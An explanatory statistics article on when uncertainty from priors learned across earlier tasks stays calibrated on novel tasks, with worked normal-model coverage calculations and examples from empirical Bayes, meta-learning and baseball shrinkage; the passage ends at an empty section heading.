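# Whether uncertainty from priors learned across tasks can be trusted on novel tasks

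## What is a prior learned from other tasks, and when is its uncertainty calibrated?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, fixed before the relevant data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, called the posterior. A learned prior is one estimated from earlier problems of the same sort. Suppose a health authority wants to know the infection rate at a newly opened hospital but has records for only thirty patients. It can use the distribution of rates at several hundred older hospitals as its prior, then update that prior with the thirty records. The resulting estimate is usually better than one based on the thirty patients alone, and its range of uncertainty is narrower.

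Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Machine-learning researchers use the same idea, which they call meta-learning, to build systems that learn a new task from a few examples. Some consider the pretraining of large language models another example. In each case, the narrower range depends on the new task being like the old ones, and it is hard to know how far to trust the stated uncertainty when it isn't.

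### The two-level model

A task is one learning problem with its own rule for generating data, such as one hospital, one table, or one function to fit. Each task is drawn from a task distribution, and the data within it are drawn from that task's rule. The learner estimates the task distribution from the data of many earlier tasks and uses the estimate as its prior on the next task. Learning theorists call this arrangement a task environment, after work by Jonathan Baxter in 2000. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2018) builds its error bounds on it.

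*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) distinguishes between uncertainty from having seen a finite number of tasks and uncertainty from having a finite amount of data within each task. If each task is a hospital, more hospitals reduce the first and more patients per hospital reduce the second. Neither kind of uncertainty includes the possibility that a new hospital comes from a different distribution.

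In the example used throughout, each task has an unknown mean μ, drawn from a normal distribution N(0, τ²), and the learner gets one noisy measurement z, drawn from N(μ, σ²). With σ = τ = 1, the prior and the measurement are equally informative, so the posterior mean is z/2, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and z. The posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/σ²) = 1/2, and the 95% interval is z/2 ± 1.96 × √½, or z/2 ± 1.39. A measurement of 2 gives an interval from −0.39 to 2.39. Without a prior, the interval would be 2 ± 1.96, or 0.04 to 3.96. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, uses the same numbers.

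The learner doesn't know τ² but can estimate it from earlier tasks. Across tasks, z has variance τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² = 1 from the average of z² over the earlier tasks gives an estimate of τ². If that average is 2.2, the estimate is 1.2 and the posterior mean becomes 0.55z instead of 0.5z. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) starts from this estimator. With thousands of earlier tasks, the error in the estimate hardly matters, so the example treats the learned prior as exactly N(0, 1) from here on.

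### What fits the model, and what only resembles it

Empirical Bayes is one way to learn a prior from other tasks. Hoff illustrates this with radon readings from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties. Each county is a task, its mean log radon level is μ, and the spread of levels across counties supplies the prior.

Bayesian meta-learning keeps the structure but replaces the single number μ with the parameters of a model. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) writes it as a hierarchy in which one shared hyperparameter sets the prior for every task. Some popular algorithms fit this hierarchy less closely. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns a set of starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent should solve a new task. Grant, Finn and colleagues showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*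 (2018) that in linear regression with squared error this is exactly empirical Bayes, with the starting weights as the prior mean. With a nonlinear network, the gradient steps correspond to an implicit prior. They also produce a single set of weights rather than a distribution, so uncertainty about the task has to be estimated another way.

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) shows both levels in a transformer's input. The transformer receives 20 datasets of 50 points each, from tasks that share a prior, followed by the target task's data. Changing the 20 datasets changes the prior. In a prior-data fitted network, which trains on simulated datasets to output Bayesian predictions, the prior is fixed in the weights once training ends.

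The idea of a prior learned across tasks applies to language models only by analogy, because a text corpus has no list of tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, described pretraining as meta-learning in the sense that the model acquires broad skills in training and uses them to adapt to the task in a prompt. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) defines tasks by assuming that the pretraining distribution contains a hidden variable that represents the task. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) treats document types, such as medicine, code or law, as the tasks, and their frequencies as something the shared parameters could encode. These choices are reasonable, but someone who divided the same corpus by author or topic would get a different task distribution, and so would count different new questions as unusual.

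There is also some evidence that language models don't behave like Bayesians even on simple data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, compared a model's direct prediction with the average of its predictions after it had generated extra data points. For a Bayesian with exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information), the two must agree, because self-generated points add no information. The models passed this test on short runs of generated points, but their predictions drifted on longer ones. The experiments used synthetic data and tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded, so they provide little evidence about current systems. They do show that the Bayesian interpretation has to be tested rather than assumed. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a low average loss alone is not evidence of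 Bayesian behaviour.

### Calibration and its measures

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them. For intervals, calibration is measured by coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Of 1,000 intervals with a nominal level of 95%, about 950 should contain the true value. If only 870 do, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

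The usual measure of a classifier's calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine predictions in five bins. The top bin holds three predictions, with confidences 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83, and two of them are right. Average confidence is 0.87 and accuracy is 0.67, so this bin adds 3/9 × 0.20, or about 0.07, to the ECE, which totals 0.10. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 (putting the confidence of exactly 0.70 in the lower bin). This sensitivity to the number of bins matters for few-shot tasks, where test sets are often small.

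A model can also have a low ECE and still make useless predictions. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0, but it does not distinguish between the pictures. Learned priors carry this risk because a system that ignores the new data and repeats the base rate from its earlier tasks behaves the same way.

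Proper scores can distinguish between models that have the same calibration error. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. Two common ones are log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Lower is better for both. Suppose 140 of 200 pictures show cats. Model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on every picture. Model B gives it 0.9 on 150 pictures, of which 135 are cats, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 are cats. Both models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but model B has the lower Brier score (0.09 versus 0.21) and the lower log loss (0.33 versus 0.61).

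*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) both split the expected score into two parts. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the outcomes occur at those probabilities. The refinement part measures how much uncertainty would remain after correcting that gap. A third model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on all 200 pictures has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.04 is calibration error (0.2 squared) and 0.21 is refinement, the same as model A's. So a bad log loss on an unfamiliar task does not by itself show miscalibration, because the task may just be hard.

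### Coverage on average and coverage for one task

The cat problem also arises in the running example. Because the means come from N(0, 1), reporting 0 ± 1.96 for every task captures the truth 95% of the time, even though this interval ignores the measurement. The intervals z ± 1.96, which ignores the prior, and z/2 ± 1.39, which uses both, also contain the truth 95% of the time. Average coverage, meaning coverage averaged over the task distribution, is therefore 95% for all three and can't be used to distinguish them.

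Task-specific coverage is how often an interval would contain a given task's μ if someone repeated that task's measurement many times. The interval 0 ± 1.96 has task-specific coverage of 100% for tasks with μ within 1.96 of zero and 0% for all others. The interval z ± 1.96 has 95% coverage for every task. The interval z/2 ± 1.39 has 99.4% coverage at μ = 0, and its coverage falls as μ moves away from zero, so it can average 95% across tasks while having much lower coverage for unusual ones.

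Armstrong and colleagues defend intervals that guarantee coverage only on average across tasks. They argue that someone who uses a learned prior for the estimate has already traded accuracy on individual units for accuracy across the group, and may as well make the same trade for the interval. They also cite a limit from John Pratt's 1961 work. A 95% interval with guaranteed coverage for every value of μ can be at most about 15% shorter, in expected length, than the interval that ignores the prior. The interval z/2 ± 1.39 is 29% shorter, which is possible only without the guarantee for each task. Hoff replies that the outlying groups, such as counties with high radon, are often the ones people care about most. Both arguments hold in their own cases, since average coverage is enough for an insurer pricing thousands of policies but of little use to a single patient.

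### Why a correct prior gives calibration on average

Write g for the task distribution and C(z) for the 95% posterior interval. If the prior equals g, average coverage is 95%, and the proof, which follows Hoff, takes three lines:

Pr(μ in C(z)) = ∫∫ 1{μ in C(z)} p(z|μ) g(μ) dz dμ

= ∫ [ ∫ 1{μ in C(z)} g(μ|z) dμ ] p(z) dz

= ∫ 0.95 p(z) dz = 0.95

The second line uses Bayes' rule to replace p(z|μ)g(μ) with g(μ|z)p(z). The bracket is then the posterior probability of the interval, which is 0.95 by design. The derivation doesn't require normal distributions or large samples. It shows why Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, say that Bayesian intervals are calibrated "by construction".

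Calibration here depends on g being both the distribution the tasks come from and the prior used to compute the posterior. Suppose the system keeps N(0, 1) as its prior while the tasks now come from N(0, 4), which has twice the standard deviation. The error μ − z/2 then has variance 1.25 instead of 0.5, and average coverage falls to about 78%. If the tasks come from N(0, 0.25) instead, coverage rises to about 99%, so a wrong prior can make intervals too wide as well as too narrow.

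Cai and colleagues also show that calibration depends on drawing the test parameters from the prior. They took a normal model with exact posteriors and drew the test parameters from the posterior for one dataset instead. Except in extreme cases, the model's posteriors were no longer calibrated. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains more generally that Bayesian inference is calibrated only when averaging over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

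The identity also yields a popular software check called simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, computes posteriors, and tests whether the intervals cover the drawn parameters at the right rate. Cai and colleagues deliberately made the posteriors in a normal model three times too narrow. The check detected the error, and a correction based on it widened the 95% intervals by a factor of 3.10, which brought coverage back to 95.2%. The check is a good test of computation, but it can't test whether the prior matches the world because the simulated tasks come from the prior itself.

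### Four ways for a task to be novel

A new task need not be a problem if it comes from the pretraining task distribution. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats such tasks as the ordinary case and refers to a shift only when test tasks come from a different distribution. The identity above covers every new draw from the pretraining distribution, including tasks unlike any in the training sample.

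A rare task is one to which the learned prior gives small but positive probability. In the running example, about one task in 16,000 has a mean at least 4 away from zero. These tasks count toward average coverage, but so little that intervals could miss the true mean in all of them without visibly changing the average.

An excluded task has prior probability zero. The normal prior allows every mean, but the example also fixes the noise at σ = 1, so it excludes a task whose measurements have a standard deviation of 3. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) creates this kind of novelty by drawing training tasks from one part of the task space and testing on the rest.

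When the task distribution shifts, each task may still be familiar, with only the frequencies changed. For example, a health authority that used to open hospitals everywhere might start opening them mainly in poor districts. Its old records include hospitals like these, but too few. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) has separate terms in its error formula for reweighted tasks and for tasks the prior doesn't cover. The reweighting term raises the error if deployment favours tasks the network handles poorly and lowers it if deployment favours tasks the network handles well. The 78% and 99% in the running example are a specific case of this effect. The paper also puts datasets of a size the network never trained on in the second group, so a familiar task can fall in that group just because it has too many examples.

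In within-task shift, the task stays the same but the model predicts at points far from the labelled examples. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) predicts the course of a patient's disease from a few observed points. Far from those points, a standard meta-learner's accuracy dropped from about 78% to 14%, yet it still put nearly all its probability on a single disease score. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.64. This can happen even when the patient is typical. A Bayesian version reduced the ECE to 0.39, a large improvement but still very poor calibration.

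Studies often mix these kinds, or say they test one but test another. Zhu and colleagues train on normal priors centred between −8 and 8, then test on priors centred outside that range, which they call out of distribution. But a normal distribution gives some density to every value, so the test tasks were also possible under the training priors, though rare, and the shifted priors make them common.

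Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, point out that much of the theory assumes training and test tasks come from one distribution, while few-shot image benchmarks build them from separate sets of image classes. The thousands of training tasks in miniImageNet use only 64 classes. If tasks were drawn at random from a pool so large that the test classes never came up in training, the training tasks would have included far more than 64 classes. The better method also depended on whether the distributions matched. Prototypical networks were more accurate than a support-vector method on a shoe-preference benchmark with matching task distributions (88.4% to 87.8%), but less accurate on miniImageNet (76.2% to 77.7%). These gaps are small, and accuracy does not measure calibration. The harder problem for calibration is that the prior exists only as network weights,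 so nobody can say whether a task built from unseen classes is rare under it or excluded.

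## Why can intervals that are right on average be wrong for an unusual task?

The prior in the running example pulls every measurement halfway towards zero, however unusual the task. For a task with true mean μ, the estimate z/2 therefore falls short by μ/2 on average. The interval's half-width is 1.39 for every task. That is more than enough when μ is 0.5, but when μ is 4 the interval runs on average from 0.61 to 3.39, which is entirely below the true mean.

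Task-specific coverage follows directly. The interval contains μ when z/2 lies within 1.386 of μ, which is the same as z lying within 2.77 of 2μ. Writing z as μ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, turns the condition into μ − 2.77 ≤ ε ≤ μ + 2.77. So

coverage at μ = Φ(2.77 + μ) − Φ(−2.77 + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| True mean μ | Share of tasks at least this far from zero | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average squared error of z/2 |
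|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 32% | 96% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 78% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 41% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 11% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1% | 6.50 |

Coverage drops below 95% once μ is more than about 1.13 from zero, which is true of roughly a quarter of tasks. Most of these tasks lose only a few percentage points, and those that lose nearly all their coverage are so rare that they barely change the average. For comparison with the last column, using z alone would give an average squared error of 1 for every task.

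The misses also fall almost entirely on one side. At μ = 4, the whole interval lies below the true mean in 89% of repetitions and almost never lies above it. Hoff plots the same coverage curve and places high-radon counties and students with low test-taking ability at its far end. For a county with dangerous radon levels, a miss means that every value in the narrow interval is too low, so the analysis makes the county look safer than it is.

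A Bayesian can correctly object that the table gives coverage for a fixed μ, while people who use the interval know only z. If the prior is right, 95% of all tasks that produce a measurement of 4 have means between 0.61 and 3.39. True means of 4 are so rare that a measurement of 4 usually comes from a more ordinary task plus a large error. Low coverage at μ = 4 is therefore no sign of faulty inference as long as N(0, 1) holds that far out. But a learned prior has the least support in its far tails. Among 1,000 earlier tasks, the expected number with means beyond ±4 is 0.06, so the figure of one in 16,000 comes from the normal formula, and the earlier tasks could hardly have contradicted it.

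A prior learned in practice can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. There may be too few earlier tasks to estimate the prior well, the prior may have the wrong shape, or the new task may not belong with the earlier ones.

### Too few earlier tasks

The running example assumes enough earlier tasks to estimate τ² precisely. With fewer tasks, an analyst who treats the estimate as exact ignores the uncertainty in τ², so the intervals are too narrow even on average.

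In 1983 Carl Morris proposed a correction, which Armstrong and colleagues write as adding 2z²(1 − ŵ)²/(n − 2) to the posterior variance, where z is the measurement, n is the number of tasks, and ŵ is the estimated weight on the measurement (½ in the running example). With 20 tasks and a measurement of 4, the variance rises from 0.50 to 0.94 and the half-width from 1.39 to 1.90. With 1,000 tasks the half-width is 1.40, almost the same as without the correction. The added variance grows with z² because the estimate is ŵ times z, so an error in the weight changes the estimate more when the measurement is large and not at all when it is zero.

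Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed a bootstrap version in 1987. It simulates many new collections of tasks from the fitted prior, re-estimates the prior from each, and averages the resulting posteriors. Variation among the re-estimated priors makes the interval wider. Both ideas are sensible, but little theory supports such corrections. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no formal result that justifies Morris's adjustment or a later bootstrap one.

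*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Xie, 2026) includes a simulation that draws task means from a normal distribution, so a normal prior has the right shape and only its estimation can go wrong. The noise variance averages ten times the variance of the means, τ². Nominal 95% intervals based on a normal prior covered 84.8% of the means with 100 tasks and 94.1% with 1,000. Xie suggests that small samples often give too low an estimate of τ², which pulls the estimates too far towards the centre and makes the intervals too short.

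So more tasks largely fix this problem if they add new information about the task distribution. The thousands of training tasks in miniImageNet reuse the same 64 image classes, so the relevant sample size for estimating how classes vary may be closer to 64 than to the number of tasks.

### A prior of the wrong shape

More tasks don't help if the analyst assumes that the task means are normally distributed and they aren't. Suppose that eight tasks in nine have a mean of exactly 0 and the ninth has a mean of 3 or −3. The variance of the means is still 1, so the estimated prior and the intervals don't change. Coverage is 99.4% for the tasks at zero and 41% for the others, which averages to 93%. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, this is about the lowest average coverage that any distribution with a variance of 1 can produce here. An analyst who checked only the average would see coverage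 fall by two points and would miss the much larger drop for one task in nine.

Average coverage can fall much further when the measurements are noisier. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for nominal 95% intervals it can drop to 74%, or 1 − 1/1.96². This figure comes from the case where the noise is very large compared with τ. The measurement then has almost no effect, and every task gets nearly the same interval, 0 ± 1.96τ, so coverage is just the share of tasks within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of tasks can lie outside that range.

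The 74% is a limit for extreme cases. Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the loss stays under five points if the weight on the measurement is at least 0.3. But weights can be lower, as in their own estimates of how growing up in each of 595 US commuting zones affects children's later income. For children from poorer families, the average weight is 0.09, and nominal 90% intervals based on a normal prior could miss 23% of the true effects instead of 10%.

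Their robust interval does not assume a normal distribution. It keeps the usual estimate but is just wide enough to allow for the worst distribution with the observed variance. The steps in the running example are as follows.

1. Keep z/2 as the centre. For a task with mean μ, it has a bias of −μ/2 and a standard deviation of ½, so the bias measured in standard deviations is b = −μ. (In general, b = −σμ/τ².)
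2. Give the interval a half-width of χ/2, where χ is the multiplier to solve for. For a given task, the interval then misses with probability Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b).
3. Average this probability over tasks. Nobody knows the distribution of b, but the average of b² must be 1, because the average of μ² is 1 and the earlier tasks supply that number.
4. Among all distributions in which b² averages 1, find the one with the highest average probability of a miss. It puts most tasks at b = 0 and the rest at a single distance on either side. Tasks further out cause more misses but use up more of the fixed average of b², so the worst case lies at the distance that gives the most misses per unit of b².
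5. Raise χ until this worst average equals 5%.

The robust interval uses a χ of about 3.26, compared with 2.77 for the ordinary interval. This increases the half-width from 1.39 to 1.63, which is still shorter than the 1.96 needed without a prior. In the worst case, which determines the larger χ, about 7% of tasks have means of ±3.7, and the robust interval contains those means only a third of the time.

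Armstrong and colleagues recommend a refinement that also uses the average fourth power of the deviations, which measures how heavy the tails are. This version doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution of means. If the means really are normal, it is only 11.4% longer than the ordinary interval at most, whenever the weight on the measurement is at least 0.1.

Xie objects that the robust method discards information. The measurements follow the distribution of the task means, blurred by noise of known size, so with enough tasks one can undo the blurring and recover the whole prior, whatever its shape. Xie estimates the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the posterior this way and uses them as the ends of the interval. The table gives average coverage and length across eight task distributions, again with noise variance ten times the variance of the means.

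| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage, 100 tasks | Average coverage, 1,000 tasks | Reduction in length against no prior, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 84.8–93.9% | 90.0–97.6% | 68–71% |
| Robust (Armstrong and colleagues) | 95.5–97.1% | 96.3–99.8% | 44–48% |
| Nonparametric (Xie) | 93.4–96.0% | 94.1–97.2% | 57–68% |

The nonparametric intervals stay closest to 95% and are clearly shorter than the robust ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust method, since Xie tested the version that uses only the variance, without the recommended refinement. The nonparametric method also has a theoretical weakness, because undoing the blur magnifies small errors. Xie proves that the gap between actual and nominal coverage shrinks only with a power of log n. For a task distribution of modest smoothness, that power is ¾, so going from a thousand tasks to a million reduces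 the error bound by only about 40%. Coverage in the simulations is much better than this rate suggests, partly because Xie tunes the method directly for average coverage and accepts longer intervals to get it.

### The case for a guarantee that holds only on average

Neither method improves coverage much for the most unusual tasks in the table. The robust interval contains the true mean 60% of the time at μ = 3, 23% at μ = 4 and 4% at μ = 5. Xie's method does no better. If the means come from N(0, 1), then with unlimited earlier tasks it reproduces the ordinary interval, and coverage at μ = 5 is still 1%. Xie does prove what the paper calls conditional coverage, but this conditions on the measurement, not the task. It is the Bayesian's earlier statement that 95% of the tasks with a given measurement have means inside the interval, which still averages over the tasks that could have produced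 that measurement.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that anyone who uses the shrunken estimate has already put the group ahead of the individual. In the running example, the average squared error of z/2 is (1 + μ²)/4, which exceeds the error of z alone once μ is more than 1.73 from zero. The coverage of the robust interval falls below 95% once μ is more than about 1.6 from zero. Both problems therefore affect nearly the same tasks, and someone who finds the interval unacceptable for those tasks should object to the estimate as well.

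They also stress how much precision a stricter guarantee would lose. In the commuting-zone data, estimating each zone separately gives the effect of an extra year of childhood there on annual adult income to within ±$643 on average. The robust intervals reduce this to ±$160. Because of Pratt's limit, an interval with guaranteed coverage for every zone can't come close to that, so requiring the guarantee would discard most of what the other zones contribute.

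This argument is weaker when people look only at the tasks that stand out. Armstrong and colleagues show that their average guarantee can fail for a subset selected based on its results, such as the teachers with the highest estimated scores, and derive a separate correction for that case.

The defence also depends on the new task being part of the group. In all the coverage results above, the new task is either another draw from the same distribution or a member of a fixed collection. If it is neither, its coverage is not part of the average that the theory controls.

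### Which earlier tasks are relevant?

In the standard example, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, predicted 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from 45 early at-bats each. They used the James–Stein estimator, which pulls each player's average towards the overall mean by a fraction estimated from the data. A 1956 theorem shows that with at least four such quantities, normal errors and equal variances, this estimator always has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, without assuming a prior. For the 18 players, its total squared error was less than a third of the raw averages' error.

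Roberto Clemente led the group with 18 hits, an average of 0.400. The estimator pulled this down to 0.294, close to the overall mean of 0.265, but he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the Clemente problem. Baseball fans already knew that Clemente was exceptional, but the method treated the other 17 players as suitable evidence about his ability.

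The Clemente example is less dramatic than its reputation, because shrinkage did him no net harm. His raw average was too high by 0.054 and his shrunken one too low by 0.052. Applying the formula from the running example to Efron's figures gives a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.35, which just includes his later average of 0.346. For Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.19 to 0.31. This misses his later average, although shrinkage halved the error of the raw average. Munson was a good hitter who had started poorly, and nothing in his first 45 at-bats could have shown that he needed different treatment.

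One remedy is to limit how far the prior can move an estimate. A normal prior pulls each estimate toward the centre by a fixed proportion of the measurement's distance from it, so the pull has no upper limit. A wider normal prior doesn't solve this, because it weakens the pull on ordinary cases by the same proportion as on unusual ones. In papers of 1971 and 1972, Efron and Morris proposed rules that compromise between the Bayes estimate and the raw measurement. They found that, for many tasks at once, such a rule could limit the risk for each task while giving up only a small part of the total reduction in risk.

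Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, get a similar effect by replacing the normal prior with distributions that make extreme cases more likely. In the running example, a double exponential prior with variance 1 (two exponential curves back to back) can move a measurement by at most 1.41. Coverage for very distant tasks then levels off at about 71% instead of falling to zero. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull on extreme measurements fades and coverage returns to 95%. Pericchi and Pérez also found that their heavy-tailed models reduced prediction error on the baseball data by up to 7%.

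Heavy tails help only if the measurement is far enough from the prior's centre to conflict with the prior. A task from a different population with a mean of 2 gives measurements that are unremarkable under the prior, so the estimates are still pulled towards the wrong centre. Near the centre, the priors that Pericchi and Pérez use pull slightly harder than the normal prior does.

Another remedy is to change the comparison group. Armstrong and colleagues pull each estimate towards a regression prediction based on known characteristics of the case, rather than towards one overall mean. Under their assumptions, average coverage then holds separately for cases with different characteristics. An analyst who worries that intervals might fail more often for women than for men can prevent this by adding gender to the regression. Clemente's record from earlier seasons could have served the same purpose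 in the baseball data. But the method only accounts for differences that someone has recorded and thought to include.

The choice of which cases to group together can change the conclusion. Efron describes a study that compared brain scans of six dyslexic children and six controls at 15,443 locations. He chose the threshold to hold the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at 10%. That threshold depends on how many large differences turn up across all the locations analysed together, so each location's result depends on the others. Analysing the whole brain together gave 198 findings, while analysing the front and back halves separately gave 281 in the front and none in the back. Efron had picked the dividing line arbitrarily, and most of the 281 findings came from one narrow band, so even the front half may have been the wrong group. Efron (2008),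 in *Simultaneous inference*, had already asked when such problems should be combined.

Morris (2008), commenting on Efron's work on large-scale testing, links its methods to cases where exchangeability is plausible, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one case from another. The 18 players weren't exchangeable in this sense, since anyone who followed baseball could have picked out Clemente beforehand. Whether exchangeability holds depends on what the analyst knows, so it can't be determined from the 45 at-bats per player.

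Efron wanted a general theory of when and how to use evidence from other cases. *Comment* (2010), a published reply, agreed that such evidence is crucial but doubted that new foundations were the answer, and recommended studying how statistical methods relate to the scientific question in each application. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2010) replied that large-scale analyses can't rely on direct evidence alone, even though indirect evidence can be dangerous. He admitted that he found it hard to know which of the many available methods suits a given problem.

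The brain scans support both sides. Deciding whether the front of the brain is a fair comparison for the back takes knowledge of brains, as the reply implies, and no formula can extract that knowledge from the 15,443 numbers. But nobody can make that judgement separately for every location, which is why Efron wanted a theory. With a pretrained network, whoever assembled the training tasks made the judgement once for all later tasks, before seeing any of them.

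## How much data from a new task does it take to override a wrong prior?

A badly chosen group of earlier tasks does less harm as the learner gets more data from the new task. So far, the learner in the running example has had only one measurement per task, which is when the prior matters most. With one measurement, the 95% interval for a task with a true mean of 5 contains that mean only about 1% of the time. Suppose the learner gets n measurements of that task instead.

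The prior N(0, 1) counts as much as one extra measurement at zero. If z̄ is the average of the n measurements, the posterior mean is therefore nz̄/(n + 1) and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). On average the estimate falls short of 5 by 5/(n + 1), and over repeated samples it has a standard deviation (its standard error) of √n/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives a bias of 5/√n standard errors. In the same units, the half-width of the interval is h = 1.96√(1 + 1/n), so

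coverage = Φ(h − 5/√n) − Φ(−h − 5/√n).

| Measurements | Bias in standard errors | Coverage at μ = 5 | Reduction in length against no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 68% | 5% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 84% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.05% |

The last two columns show that the benefit of the prior fades faster than the harm. The reduction in interval length shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With ten measurements, the prior makes the interval only 5% shorter but still lowers coverage by 27 points for this task.

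For a task with true mean μ, a prior N(0, τ²) and noise variance σ², the posterior mean's bias is σμ/(τ²√n) standard errors after n observations. A task twice as far from the prior's centre therefore needs four times as much data to reach about the same coverage. Halving τ quadruples the bias, so the task needs about 16 times as much data. A learned prior that is both narrow and wrong can therefore take a lot of data to override.

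### The general theorem and its conditions

Coverage recovers in many other models too, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Informally, as independent measurements accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable), with the same variance as that estimate has over repeated samples. The coverage of a 95% posterior interval for the task at hand therefore approaches 95%, whatever the prior was.

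The theorem requires a correct, smooth model of the measurements, with a fixed number of parameters that the data can distinguish. The true value must lie strictly inside the allowed range, and the prior density must be continuous and positive there. A neural network with millions of weights and fifty training examples is far from meeting these conditions.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed to override the prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, criticize a similar argument for sequential decisions for the same reason. That argument requires only that the prior give the truth a "grain" of probability. Their example is a news website that can recommend only a few articles before a new user leaves. Few-shot learning has the same limit on data by definition,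 since the learned prior is meant to avoid the need for a hundred examples.

### When the prior excludes the truth

Suppose all the earlier tasks had means below 3, and the learned prior is N(0, 1) cut off at 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, so the posterior density is zero wherever the prior density is zero. The table shows the results when the true mean is 5 and the measurements average exactly 5.

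| Measurements | Range that holds 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 to 3 |
| 10 | 2.84 to 3 |
| 100 | 2.985 to 3 |

Coverage is 0% at every sample size. The posterior concentrates at 3 because that is the allowed value closest to the truth. Its width shrinks roughly as 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n, so the learner becomes confident in the wrong answer faster than it would have in the right one. More generally, the posterior tends to concentrate on the allowed rule with the smallest KL divergence from the true one (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another).

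On an excluded task, the uncertainty can also be wrong even when the estimate is accurate. If the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the posterior mean still converges to the true mean, but the interval is a third as wide as it should be. Coverage settles at 49%, and more data doesn't improve it.

Data can overturn a prior that gives the truth a tiny probability rather than zero. Suppose a prior allows only means of 0 and 5 and gives the second a probability of one in a million. Each measurement from a task at 5 typically multiplies the odds in its favour by about 270,000, so two measurements are usually enough to overturn the prior. If the second mean were 0.5 instead, it would take over a hundred. Covering tasks unlike any seen before therefore takes only a little of the prior's probability, provided someone can write the prior down and edit it.

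### Tail behaviour

A prior that gives every value positive density can still be slow to yield to conflicting data. With a normal prior and normal noise, a single measurement of 20 gives a posterior of 10 ± 1.39, a range that is very improbable judged by either the prior or the measurement alone. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the prior's pull on the estimate grows without limit as the measurement moves further away.

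Heavier tails change this because the pull of a Cauchy distribution on the estimate weakens at large distances, as in the heavy-tailed priors of Pericchi and Pérez. With a Cauchy prior and normal noise, the most probable mean after a measurement of 20 is 19.9. With a normal prior and Cauchy noise, it is 0.1, because the model treats the measurement as an outlier and the estimate stays near the value learned from earlier tasks. If both are Cauchy, the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 20.

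So the outcome depends on which of the two distributions has the lighter tails, and analysts often choose both for convenience.

### Robust mixture priors

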